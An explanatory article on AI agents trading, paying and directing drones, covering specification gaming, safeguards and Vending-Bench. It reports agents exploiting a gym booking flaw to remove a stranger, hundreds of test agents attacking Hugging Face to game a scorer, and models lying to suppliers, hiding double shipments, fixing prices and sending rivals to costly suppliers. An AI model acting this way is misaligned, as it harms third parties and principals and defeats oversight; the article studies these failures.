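# AI agents in control of money and machines: gaming of goals, manipulation, self-preservation and safeguards

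## What does it mean for an AI agent to control money or machines?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no approval of each step. Most recent agents are built around a large language model, the kind that answers questions in ChatGPT or Claude. The model becomes an agent when it gets access to tools, which are functions in other software that fetch a share price, place an order, pay a merchant or send a drone somewhere. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about a share, but an agent with access to a brokerage account can buy the share itself.

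During 2026, such agents became available to ordinary brokerage customers, and the US military began testing software that directs drones in a similar way. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity analyst, told Scripps News that autonomy is the defining feature of an agent. He said a "rogue" agent is not necessarily malicious, because it may be carrying out its task in a way its developer did not anticipate.

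### How an agent works

Suppose a customer of Robinhood, a US online broker, wants an agent to buy $100 of a certain share whenever the price drops by 2% or more in a day. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes an instruction much like this among its samples. The agent handles it in a loop:

1. It observes. A program hands the model the instruction, along with any information that has come in so far.
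2. It reasons. The model writes out, as text, what the next step should be.
3. It calls a tool. Part of the model's text is a request in a fixed format, which names a function and fills in the details, and the program runs that function.
4. It reads the result. The program adds the tool's answer to the text in front of the model, and the loop begins again.

In their survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) call this pattern ReAct, for "reason and act". The model itself only produces text, and other software carries out the actions.

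The software an AI agent is connected to determines what the agent can do. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools. Seven fetch information, such as live quotes with the previous closing price, and one simulates an order and returns warnings. Only the remaining two change anything, by placing or canceling an order. The agent uses these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside services.

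A fixed trading program could follow the same instruction with a single rule that buys $100 of shares whenever the price is below 98% of yesterday's close. Unless a programmer had planned for stock splits, it would buy even on the day the company splits each share into two and the price halves for no economic reason. A language-model agent can read the news about the split and hold off. It can also misread the news, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will do by reading its code.

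Another kind of controller learns by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. It needs no language at all. Aldridge and colleagues give the standard formula for what such a controller maximises:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_{t}\right]$$

Here π is the policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and R<sub>t</sub> is the reward at time t. The discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total. Anything the designer leaves out of the formula does not affect that total. In trading, the reward is often the return divided by the volatility (how much the price has been swinging), so a 1% gain scores 0.5 when volatility is 2% and 0.25 when it is 4%. This encourages the controller to hold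 less in volatile markets.

The two designs overlap because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. A language-model agent therefore acts on both its current instruction and habits that earned reward in training. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, thinks that how much firms automate matters more to the history of financial automation than how sophisticated their models are. Firms first used fixed rules, then machine-learned predictions, and now automate whole workflows, from gathering information to placing the order.

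### Principals, objectives and degrees of control

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, in this example the customer. Robinhood supplies the account and another company supplies the model, but neither is the principal. The objective is the goal or score that the agent receives or that its developers train it on, and it may differ from what the principal wants. The customer presumably doesn't want to keep buying shares in a company that is going bankrupt, but an agent following her instruction would do so, 2% at a time. A similar gap could arise in trained systems. Finder, a financial comparison service, reports that FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, has warned that a badly designed reward function could steer an agent towards decisions that harm the investor.

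An action is anything the agent does through a tool. Actions vary widely in their possible consequences, so control comes in degrees.

The weakest degree of control is read access. ChatGPT's finance feature can read a user's balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot change anything in the accounts, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). The second degree is proposing an action. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings, which the user has to set up. The third is preparing the transaction and waiting for the user's approval, and the fourth is acting without approval.

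A single product can span several of these. A Robinhood customer who connects an outside agent lets it read all of her Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, but it can trade only in a separate account that she funds for it. She chooses whether it asks before trading. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises approvals as on by default for the company's newer in-house agents. Robinhood warns that a customer who tells a connected agent to act without asking should expect trades she never confirmed. She can stop requiring approval with one sentence or one setting, and she has a good reason to do so if she has just approved forty requests in a row.

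### From the model's output to the effect

Buying a plane ticket shows where the stopping points lie. Robinhood (2026) suggested finding the cheapest flight as a job for an agent when it launched its agent products in May. The agent pays with a virtual card, for which, as Quartz (2026) reported, the customer sets a spending limit and decides whether to approve each purchase. The order then passes through these stages:

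1. The model writes a request to pay a certain airline a certain sum. It could instead ask a question or decline, but this check is only as good as the model's grasp of the situation.
2. The program running the agent receives the request. It can hold the request and show it to the customer, if someone has configured it to.
3. The request reaches Robinhood's side. The spending limit applies here, and so does the customer's approval if she has asked for it.
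4. The card issuer and the airline process the charge. Either can refuse it, for instance on suspicion of fraud.
5. The airline issues the ticket. From here on nobody can stop the payment, and the customer can only seek a refund or dispute the charge.

The spending limit is useful because it holds whatever the model writes, but it checks only the amount. A $300 ticket for the wrong week falls within a $400 limit, so the mistake will go through unless the model detects it or the customer spots it on the screen before tapping.

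A drone command passes through similar steps. Fury, software from the startup Scout AI, directs drones and ground vehicles from spoken orders. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, which relies on the company's account, a commander can say "find the red vehicle" and leave the method to the software. The model makes a plan, perhaps sending another drone ahead to scout, and translates each step into code for the particular machine. The machine's existing flight controls keep it stable while it runs the code.

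The commander can withhold the order, and the model can reply with a clarifying question. Software between the model and the drone, or the flight controls themselves, could reject commands outside a permitted list or area, though New Atlas mentions no such limit for Fury. While the radio link works, the commander can call the drone back. As with the card, the checks nearest the hardware are the simplest and use the least information. For example, the code that keeps a drone level has no information about who is in the red vehicle.

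The radio link is the weak point, because an enemy can jam it. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports that Neros Technologies, a US drone maker, says its Archer drone can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected. The company recommends this feature for places where communications fail. The autonomy is narrow, since a person picked the target and no general-purpose model is involved. But if the link is down for the last stretch of the flight, that person can't call off the drone.

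### What decides how bad a mistake can be

The severity of a mistake depends on four properties, none of which is the model's capability. Gong argues similarly that, across whole markets, risk depends less on the models' intelligence than on how firms spread them, connect them to execution and govern them.

The first consideration is whether an action can be reversed, because that determines whether noticing a mistake does any good. A drone strike can't be undone at all. An agent or its principal can cancel an open buy order for shares, but once the order has gone through, the principal can only sell the shares at the current price. A cryptocurrency transfer is harder to reverse, since there is usually no bank in the middle to recover the money. In February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter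 of a million dollars by the bot's own account, as relayed by Finder.

An agent's speed matters relative to how fast a human can react. Robinhood warns that strategies run by AI can "move quickly" and be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Even an agent that trades slowly can act before its principal is able to react if it trades overnight while the principal sleeps.

The size of an agent's authority is how much money or force it can commit. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives agents an isolated sub-account and lets users limit the capital, the permitted assets and the size of each trade, according to Finder's comparison of brokers' disclosures. Webull's agents connect to the customer's main account. A limit of $200 per trade still allows $20,000 of trading over a hundred trades, so the account balance sets the maximum loss, and it does so only for some assets. A customer who buys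 shares outright with her own cash can lose no more than that cash, and shares were all that Robinhood's connected agents could trade at launch. The company plans to add options and futures, and its own risk disclosures warn that some options strategies can lose more than the customer put in.

The last property is how many other parties an agent's actions affect. A bad purchase of shares in a large company mostly hurts the buyer, while a drone endangers whoever is nearby. The worry with trading agents is that many of them will make small mistakes in the same direction. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, a report for Fortune, Roberts (2026) raises the hypothetical possibility that agents might rush into or out of an asset together. The Robinhood demonstration he saw offered only three models, and customers whose agents run on the same model and read the same news could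 easily end up making similar trades.

### Where such agents stand in late 2026

Agents have gone furthest with ordinary people's money in trading. In May Robinhood let technically minded customers connect their own agents, and at the end of September it began offering ready-made ones, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts reports that users can set up "Loops", standing instructions to check the market each morning or look for trades overnight. Public, eToro, Coinbase and Webull also let customers connect agents. SoFi's version, Composer, looks closer to an old-fashioned trading program because, although an AI helps write the strategy, the customer fixes the rules in advance and can test them on past prices. Finder read the disclosures of all these companies except eToro and found that each leaves the risk of investment decisions with the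 customer.

How much these agents do is harder to determine. Robinhood told Roberts that customers had opened more than 150,000 agent accounts by late September and that agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on its platform. If all of those transactions came from these accounts, each account would average about 200 a day. The figure probably counts each price lookup as a transaction. If it doesn't, very few customers are approving trades one by one.

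Gong predicted in April that agents would soon have "bounded autonomy", working as supervised co-pilots and as tightly constrained tools for execution. Robinhood's rollout fits that prediction only in part, because the separate account limits the money an agent can use but supervision is up to the customer.

Personal assistants linked to bank accounts can so far only read them. OpenAI opened its feature to the top tier of US subscribers in May and to a cheaper tier in June, with connections to more than 12,000 financial institutions. Anthropic has since announced a competing feature for Claude, and Engadget's *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* confirms that both have read-only access. This may change, as OpenAI writes that it wants to move from answering questions to taking actions, such as submitting a credit card application inside ChatGPT. The US Comptroller of the Currency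 told Scripps News that banks are strengthening their defences against outside agents.

The use of general-purpose models to control military drones is still at the stage of demonstrations and contests. Scout AI has shown Fury directing a team of drones that destroyed a target. The Pentagon is running a competition worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet in plain language. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports live testing with operators, but the Pentagon will publish results only when the competition ends. It is buying drones in bulk, including 14,000 from Neros, under a separate programme.

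An agent in any of these settings can make a plain mistake, as Lobstar Wilde did. Three other failures arise from how an agent pursues its goal. In specification gaming, the agent scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. In manipulation, it changes what others believe or do through deception, pressure or false signals. In shutdown resistance, it prevents or delays a shutdown by its principal, whatever the cause of its behavior.

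## How can an agent hit its target and defeat its purpose?

Suppose a company has an agent settle incoming payments and scores it on how many it settles. In one day 1,000 payments arrive, 100 of them fraudulent. Each valid payment earns the company £1 and each fraudulent one costs it £80. The agent can check payments before settling them, and for simplicity we assume the check is free and catches every fraud.

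| What the agent does | Payments settled | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every payment | 900 | gains £900 |
| Checks none | 1,000 | loses £7,100 |

Without the checks, the company still earns £900 on the valid payments but loses £8,000 on the fraudulent ones, while the agent's score rises by 11%. The agent can cause this loss without bad intent or any understanding of fraud. Skipping the checks settles more payments, so training or planning that favours a higher count will favour skipping them.

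This is specification gaming. The count of settled payments is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company cares about, and the agent has raised the count in a way that harms the company. People do this too. Some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings.

### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. "Reward hacking" is the usual name for specification gaming in reinforcement learning. They compare two reward functions, the true one and the proxy, and write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect to earn. The two rewards are hackable if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, such that

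$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true value. In the payment example, π checks everything and π′ checks nothing, so switching raises the proxy from 900 to 1,000 and turns a gain of £900 into a loss of £7,100. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Whether a pair exists depends on what the agent can do. If the company's software ran the check automatically and the agent could not bypass it, π′ would not be available.

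A simplified objective is sometimes safe. In an example from the paper, a robot cleans some or all of three rooms, and its owner values each room at 1. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms that earns more reward is never worse for her than one that earns less. But if she rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which she values twice as much.

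Even the two-room proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. One policy might always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first scores 1 on the proxy and the second scores 0.9, because the proxy doesn't count the kitchen. But the owner gets one clean room from the first policy and an average of 1.9 from the second.

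Skalse and colleagues prove that this is true in general. If the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The result also holds if the agent can choose only among policies that score close to the maximum, or only among policies that almost always act the same way in the same situation.

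The proof is easiest to follow for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then stick to one of two policies. Suppose the two rewards never disagree, so that one policy is best by both and another is worst by both. Suppose also that a third policy has the same true value as a mixture that plays the best policy 40% of the time and the worst policy otherwise, but the same proxy value as a 60% mixture. A 50% mixture then beats the third policy on true value and loses to it on the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards never disagree. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, which means the rewards rank all policies identically. The result also holds for agents that can't remember a coin toss, but the proof is longer.

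The theorem has an exception for finite lists of policies. For any such list, there is a non-trivial proxy that differs from the true ranking and is still unhackable. An agent that picks from a short list is therefore in a better position than one that can do anything its tools allow, although somebody still has to find the right proxy for that list.

Hackability is less worrying in practice than it sounds, because the definition also counts harmless cases. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and score badly on dishes, which technically makes its reward hackable, but it isn't going to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues note that hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw optimisation go wrong in five. In some such experiments the true reward first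 rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a developer who stopped testing during the first phase would have concluded that the proxy was fine.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls the unhackability test too restrictive and proposes a definition closer to what people usually mean. It starts from a reference policy, such as the way a competent clerk does the job now. The proxy must correlate with the true reward when the clerk is at work, since otherwise nobody would have chosen it. Hacking occurs if the policy that is best by the proxy does worse than the clerk on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as

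$$J_{r}(\pi^{*}_{\tilde r}) < J_{r}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r is the true reward, r̃ the proxy and π\*<sub>r̃</sub> the policy that maximises the proxy.

The payment agent meets this definition too. For a clerk who checks everything, each settled payment earns £1 and each refused payment earns nothing, so the proxy and the true value correlate perfectly. The correlation holds only because the clerk checks, so the company could study years of the clerk's records without finding any fault in its score.

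### From a boat race to Hugging Face

The older cases come from simulations and laboratories. In 2016 OpenAI researchers described a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups for points instead of following the track. A year later they reported on a robot meant to grasp an object. A model rewarded the robot based on its progress as seen through a camera, and the robot learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that the model rewarded it by mistake. In 2021 another group found that a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah had learned to cartwheel, which beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. These failures hurt nobody, and researchers could see them on video.

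A more ordinary case became public in August 2026. An Australian man had asked his AI assistant to book him into a full gym class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The system did not stop customers from cancelling each other's places, and the assistant used this gap to remove a stranger from the list.

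The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, responded the next day. ASD (2026), which relied on a report by ABC News, described the incident as an example of the risk of specification gaming. It added that the user had not explicitly approved the action and that the agent could not undo it. The assistant fulfilled the literal request, since the man moved up the list, but the person who lost out was not its principal and had no say in the instruction.

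A month earlier, something similar had happened on a far larger scale at OpenAI. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent has to break into software through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. An automated scorer decides whether the agent has passed. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness did not allow a break-in, so an agent could pass them only by cheating.

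METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another made contact and began to cooperate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

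METR concluded that the attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company was "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by a wish to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them and disqualify any obtained by the wrong method. They attacked the company to get past this check. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never built it.

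METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read themselves. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", so their counts are rough. The finding on motive looks firmer, because most of the agents' messages in the two days before the attack were about ways to fool the evaluation. These agents were not typical, since they were taking a hacking test and some ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The gym assistant is a better guide to what a consumer might encounter, because it was doing an everyday errand, but it is a single case.

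Developers can't simply train this persistence away, because they also want it. Axios reports the two incidents alongside a mathematical advance that Anthropic's Claude made in the same month, after 650 failed ideas. An agent that gave up at the first obstacle would have left the gym's waiting list alone, but it would also have made little progress on the mathematics.

### Gaming, plain error and a wrongly learned goal

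Some bad outcomes are errors rather than gaming. Lobstar Wilde's oversized tip was an error because it served neither the owner's purpose nor any objective that anyone had given the bot.

A wrongly learned goal is harder to spot. Suppose the company corrects its score and rewards the payment agent for actual profit. In the training data, every fraudulent payment comes from an account less than a week old. The agent learns to refuse new accounts and settle everything else, and it gets a perfect score. Then fraudsters start using older accounts, and the agent settles their payments as confidently as before. The objective was right, but the training examples fitted two goals and the agent learned the wrong one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

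The score at the moment things go wrong helps distinguish gaming from other failures. An agent that is gaming its goal has a good score while its principal loses out. If the agent has instead made a plain error or learned the wrong goal, a correct score falls as the principal loses out, so anyone who keeps measuring will notice. A wrongly learned goal differs from an error because it produces consistent behavior, with the agent competently refusing new accounts and accepting old ones every day.

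The test works less well for language-model agents, which usually have an instruction instead of a numerical score. The gym assistant may have gamed its instruction, as ASD's comparison suggests. Or its training may have rewarded finished tasks so heavily that it learned to finish them by any available means, in which case the fault is a wrongly learned goal. Neither ASD nor Axios gives enough detail to tell which happened. The developer would need to know, because a more careful instruction would help in the first case but the second calls for different training.

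### Adding constraints

A better objective can prevent harms that the company has thought of and can measure. If the company subtracts £80 from the score for every fraudulent payment, for example, the agent will start checking again. For other harms, Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who use a reward at all have to restrict the policies open to the agent or limit how hard it optimises.

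A constraint does the first of these. The agent still maximises its score, but only among policies that keep some other quantity within a limit. Suppose the company keeps the payment count as the objective and adds that fraudulent payments may make up no more than 1% of those settled. The agent settles all 900 valid payments, then as many fraudulent ones as the limit allows, because each extra payment adds to its score. It can add nine, which are 0.99% of the new total of 909. They cost £720, so the company's profit drops from £900 to £180. With a limit of 2%, the agent would settle 18 fraudulent payments and the company would lose £540.

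An agent under pressure to score well will tend to go right up to a limit, so the limit has to be set at the right level, not just a reasonable one. It also has to measure the right thing. If the company counts only the frauds that the agent reports, the agent can meet the limit by reporting fewer of them.

People also leave some constraints unstated. Someone asking an agent to book a gym class wouldn't think to add "and don't cancel anybody else's place", and a list long enough to cover every such case would be useless as an instruction.

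A language model can also recognise a constraint and break it anyway. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models in scenarios where hitting a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety constraints. Each scenario had one version that directly ordered the agent to achieve the outcome and another that only put it under pressure from the target, so that any violation was the agent's own choice. The models broke constraints in between 0.0% and 62.8% of cases, with most doing so in at least a quarter of cases. Some later judged their own conduct to be unethical.

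So ignorance of the rules can't fully explain why agents break them. The agents at OpenAI also acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. The benchmark dates from December 2025 and developers have replaced many models since, so its percentages may not describe current models. The score of 0.0% is encouraging in one respect, because at least one model kept to the constraints throughout. Spending caps and other limits outside the model avoid the problem of agents knowingly breaking rules.

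### Penalising side effects

Since nobody can list every possible harm, some researchers have tried to penalise side effects in general. The best-known method is attainable utility preservation. Its starting point is that careless damage usually makes many other goals harder to reach, whatever those goals are. A robot that smashes a shelf can no longer stock the shelf, tidy it or move it. The designer therefore gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and reduces its reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. In its usual form the adjusted reward is

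$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Here R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s, and Q<sub>i</sub>(s,a) is the most the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal i after that action. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a delivery if it drives through a stack of crates, and 8 if it takes a detour that disturbs nothing. Toppling the crates blocks an aisle, which changes what the robot could achieve on four auxiliary goals by 0, 2, 4 and 6 points, an average of 3. The penalty is this average multiplied by λ. If λ is 1, the shortcut is worth 7 points and the robot takes the detour. If λ is 0.5, the shortcut is worth 8.5 points and the robot knocks over the crates. The penalty can protect the crates without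 anyone telling the robot that they matter, but only if someone sets λ high enough.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which introduced the method, found that random auxiliary goals were enough to avoid side effects in small test environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested it in a richer simulated world and found that a single random goal was enough. Their agents completed the task and avoided "many side effects". This is a good result for so little information, but not a guarantee, because a payment system or a city street contains far more that an agent could damage than these simulations did.

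The method has a more basic weakness for agents that deal with other people. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the penalty measures changes in the agent's own abilities. Removing a stranger from the waiting list harmed the stranger, but the gym assistant could still pursue almost any other goal as well as before, so its penalty would have been close to zero. *Be Considerate* discusses alternatives that reward the agent for preserving what other people can do. To use them, the gym assistant would have needed to estimate how much a place in the class mattered to someone it knew almost nothing about.

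Money causes the opposite problem, because the formula penalises any change in what the agent can achieve, including an improvement. A trading agent that makes £10,000 is then better placed to reach nearly every goal that money helps with, so the formula treats its profit much like a loss. The designer could exempt profits, but she would then again have to list which effects count.

### Choosing from ordinary actions

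Quantilization leaves the objective alone and limits how hard the agent pursues it. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises her work, opens with an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will cause the crash if that pays best. A quantilizer chooses differently:

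1. It starts from a base distribution, for example the actions that human traders would take in the same situation, weighted by how often they take them.
2. It ranks these actions by how well it expects them to score on the objective.
3. It keeps the top fraction q, say the best 1%.
4. It picks one of those at random, with the more common actions more likely to come up.

The agent still does better than a typical human, because it picks only from actions that rank in the top 1%. But it can't concentrate on one strange action. Keeping a fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before, so the same factor limits the probability of harm:

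$$P_{\text{quantilizer}}(\text{harm}) \le \frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{harm})}{q} = \frac{1/100{,}000}{0.01} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

Suppose an agent can choose among 100,000 equally common actions, one of which crashes the market. The top 1% contains 1,000 actions, and a quantilizer picks one of them at random. Even if the crash ranks first, the quantilizer picks it once in 1,000 times, whereas a score-maximising agent would pick it every time. This bound holds even if nobody has identified the harmful action or written a rule against it. Neither a constraint nor a corrected objective can provide that protection.

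Quantilization would probably have protected the stranger at the gym. Most people who want to move up a waiting list wait or ring the front desk. Hardly any break into the booking system, so an agent that samples from what gym members do would rarely break in either.

Quantilization would not have protected the payment company if its clerks sometimes cut corners. Suppose they skip the checks on 2% of days and settle the most payments on those days. Those days then fill the entire top 1%, so the quantilizer skips the checks every time. The formula gives 2% divided by 1%, or 200%, so it sets no effective limit. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by Ryan Carey, makes explicit the assumption that people may leave some failures out of an objective, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. A manager who scores clerks on volume and ignores fraud has left out that kind of mistake.

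Repetition also weakens the guarantee. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is tolerable for a single decision, but an agent that runs the full risk independently on each of 1,000 trades has a 63% chance of causing the harm at least once. The guarantee is weaker still if the harm comes from a combination of actions. One decision at q = 1% can make a harmful action 100 times as likely as it was among humans, and two separate decisions can make a harmful pair 10,000 times as likely. For example, a trading agent might make a small, ordinary sale every minute until the total moves the market. Quantilizing the whole day's plan at once would reduce the factor to 100, but the designer would then need to know how often people follow each possible plan for a day.

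MIRI concedes that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution and do badly where ordinary actions already tend to turn out very well or very badly. Human options traders, for example, regularly make bets that could ruin them, and accept the risk because other bets pay off. A quantilizer that learns from those traders may take on up to a hundred times their expected losses, with no guarantee that its gains will rise in proportion.

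## What do agents do to rivals, suppliers and customers when told to win?

The gym class had a fixed number of places, so the assistant could move its user up the waiting list only if someone else lost out. Businesses competing for the same customers are in that position every day. An agent scored on its rank, or on its share of a fixed pool of customers, can gain by harming a competitor as well as by doing its own job better.

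Much of the evidence on what agents do when told to win comes from Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which language models run vending machines. The company has tested new models on it all year. Several of them lied to suppliers, fixed prices with rivals and ignored customers who asked for refunds, though the model with the highest score did not lie.

### Why a contest changes what pays

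Suppose two vending machines, A and B, stand side by side. A hundred people a day buy one drink each, fifty from each machine, and every drink earns its seller $1. Each machine therefore makes $50 a day. An agent runs machine A and has four ideas:

| What A's agent does | A's profit | B's profit | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks better drinks, which attract ten new customers | $60 | $50 | $10 |
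| Steers B to an expensive supplier, so B raises its price and ten customers switch to A | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Spends $5 on making B waste $20 | $45 | $30 | $15 |
| Agrees with B to charge 50 cents more, and ten customers stop buying | $67.50 | $67.50 | $0 |

If the agent's score is its own profit, better drinks and the trick on B raise the score by the same amount, though the trick would earn nothing if B weren't there. If the score is the agent's lead over B, the trick raises it twice as much as better drinks do, and even losing $5 raises the score as long as B loses more.

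Price-fixing, by contrast, is the best of the four ideas for an agent that wants profit, but it does nothing for an agent that only wants to be ahead. So a company should watch for cartels if it scores its agents on profit, and for sabotage if it ranks them against each other.

### How Vending-Bench works

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the benchmark. An agent gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for wholesalers and orders from them by email. Deliveries arrive at a storage room, and the agent uses a tool to move stock into the machine. It also has tools for keeping notes and reminders. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The agent owes $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a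 row.

Some suppliers in the simulation are also dishonest, quoting absurd prices or trying a bait and switch. Others deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds. A full simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

Andon Labs set out to measure whether a model can run a business coherently for a year, and found misconduct in the transcripts. In the instructions, it names the agent Charles Paxton and tells it that the company that owns the machine will not help. It also tells the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, and that only the balance at the end of the year counts.

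In the Arena, the multi-agent version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and cooperate, but each agent's score is its own final balance. The agents therefore compete for customers more than for rank, although TechRepublic describes the mission as making more money than the other models. An agent can also complain to management. In the contest that included Claude Opus 5, every complaint got the same automated reply that management might or might not act, and management never acted.

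Press reports have confused the solo and competitive versions of the test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents Opus 5's record of $11,182 as the result of a year of competition, but Opus 5 averaged that sum when it played alone. GPT-6 Astra has since beaten that record with $15,515. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second. The Japanese site TechFeed puts its balance there at about $7,000, against $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3,200 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

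### Lying to suppliers

Language models often misremember prices, so a false figure in an email may be a mistake. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Claude Opus 5.5 easily meets this test. On day 200 of one run, it needed a new supplier. It calculated that it had been paying its old one about 1.2 times a benchmark price, and its target was 0.95 times the benchmark. It multiplied the real prices by about 0.79 (0.95 divided by 1.2) and told the new supplier that the old one had charged these lower amounts for months, when the actual period was about three weeks. For example, it reported a price of $0.95 for a can of cola that had cost about $1.20.

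In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. After failing to get a discount from its supplier, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which cut the cost of a soda by about a quarter. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, asked one wholesaler to match $2.45 when that wholesaler's price was $2.55. Two steps later, it told another supplier that it was being offered $2.45.

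Claude Opus 4.6, which Andon Labs tested in February, also lied about itself. According to Claude World, it told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. The claim got it a 40% discount, but it was buying from competitors at the time and placed only one more order with that supplier.

Some readers will find these cases mild, since human buyers also bluff about rival offers. Other conduct is harder to excuse as haggling. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and it sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 hid that suppliers had sent it the same shipment twice, and wrote in its notes that it should do this as a policy. An agent rereads its notes throughout the year, so a note like that can lead it to repeat the deception.

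### Cartels, truces and dependent rivals

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 also recruited all three of its competitors to fix prices, and bottled water went up to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes it as saying, "My pricing coordination worked!" Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers, much as in the second row of the table, and denied it several simulated months later. When one rival was badly short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it chocolate bars at a steep markup.

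Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no lies to suppliers and no attempts to gain power over competitors, but the model still fixed prices, though less often. In one game it considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, concluded that the rules seemed to allow collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also tried to enforce the price agreements. When a rival cut its prices, the model warned that it and another agent had far larger reserves and that the rival would "bleed out first" in a price war.

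Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Across five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in one run Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" and leave it with "plausible deniability".

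Fable 5 may have colluded more partly because it sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. But the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate prices was also more than twice as high.

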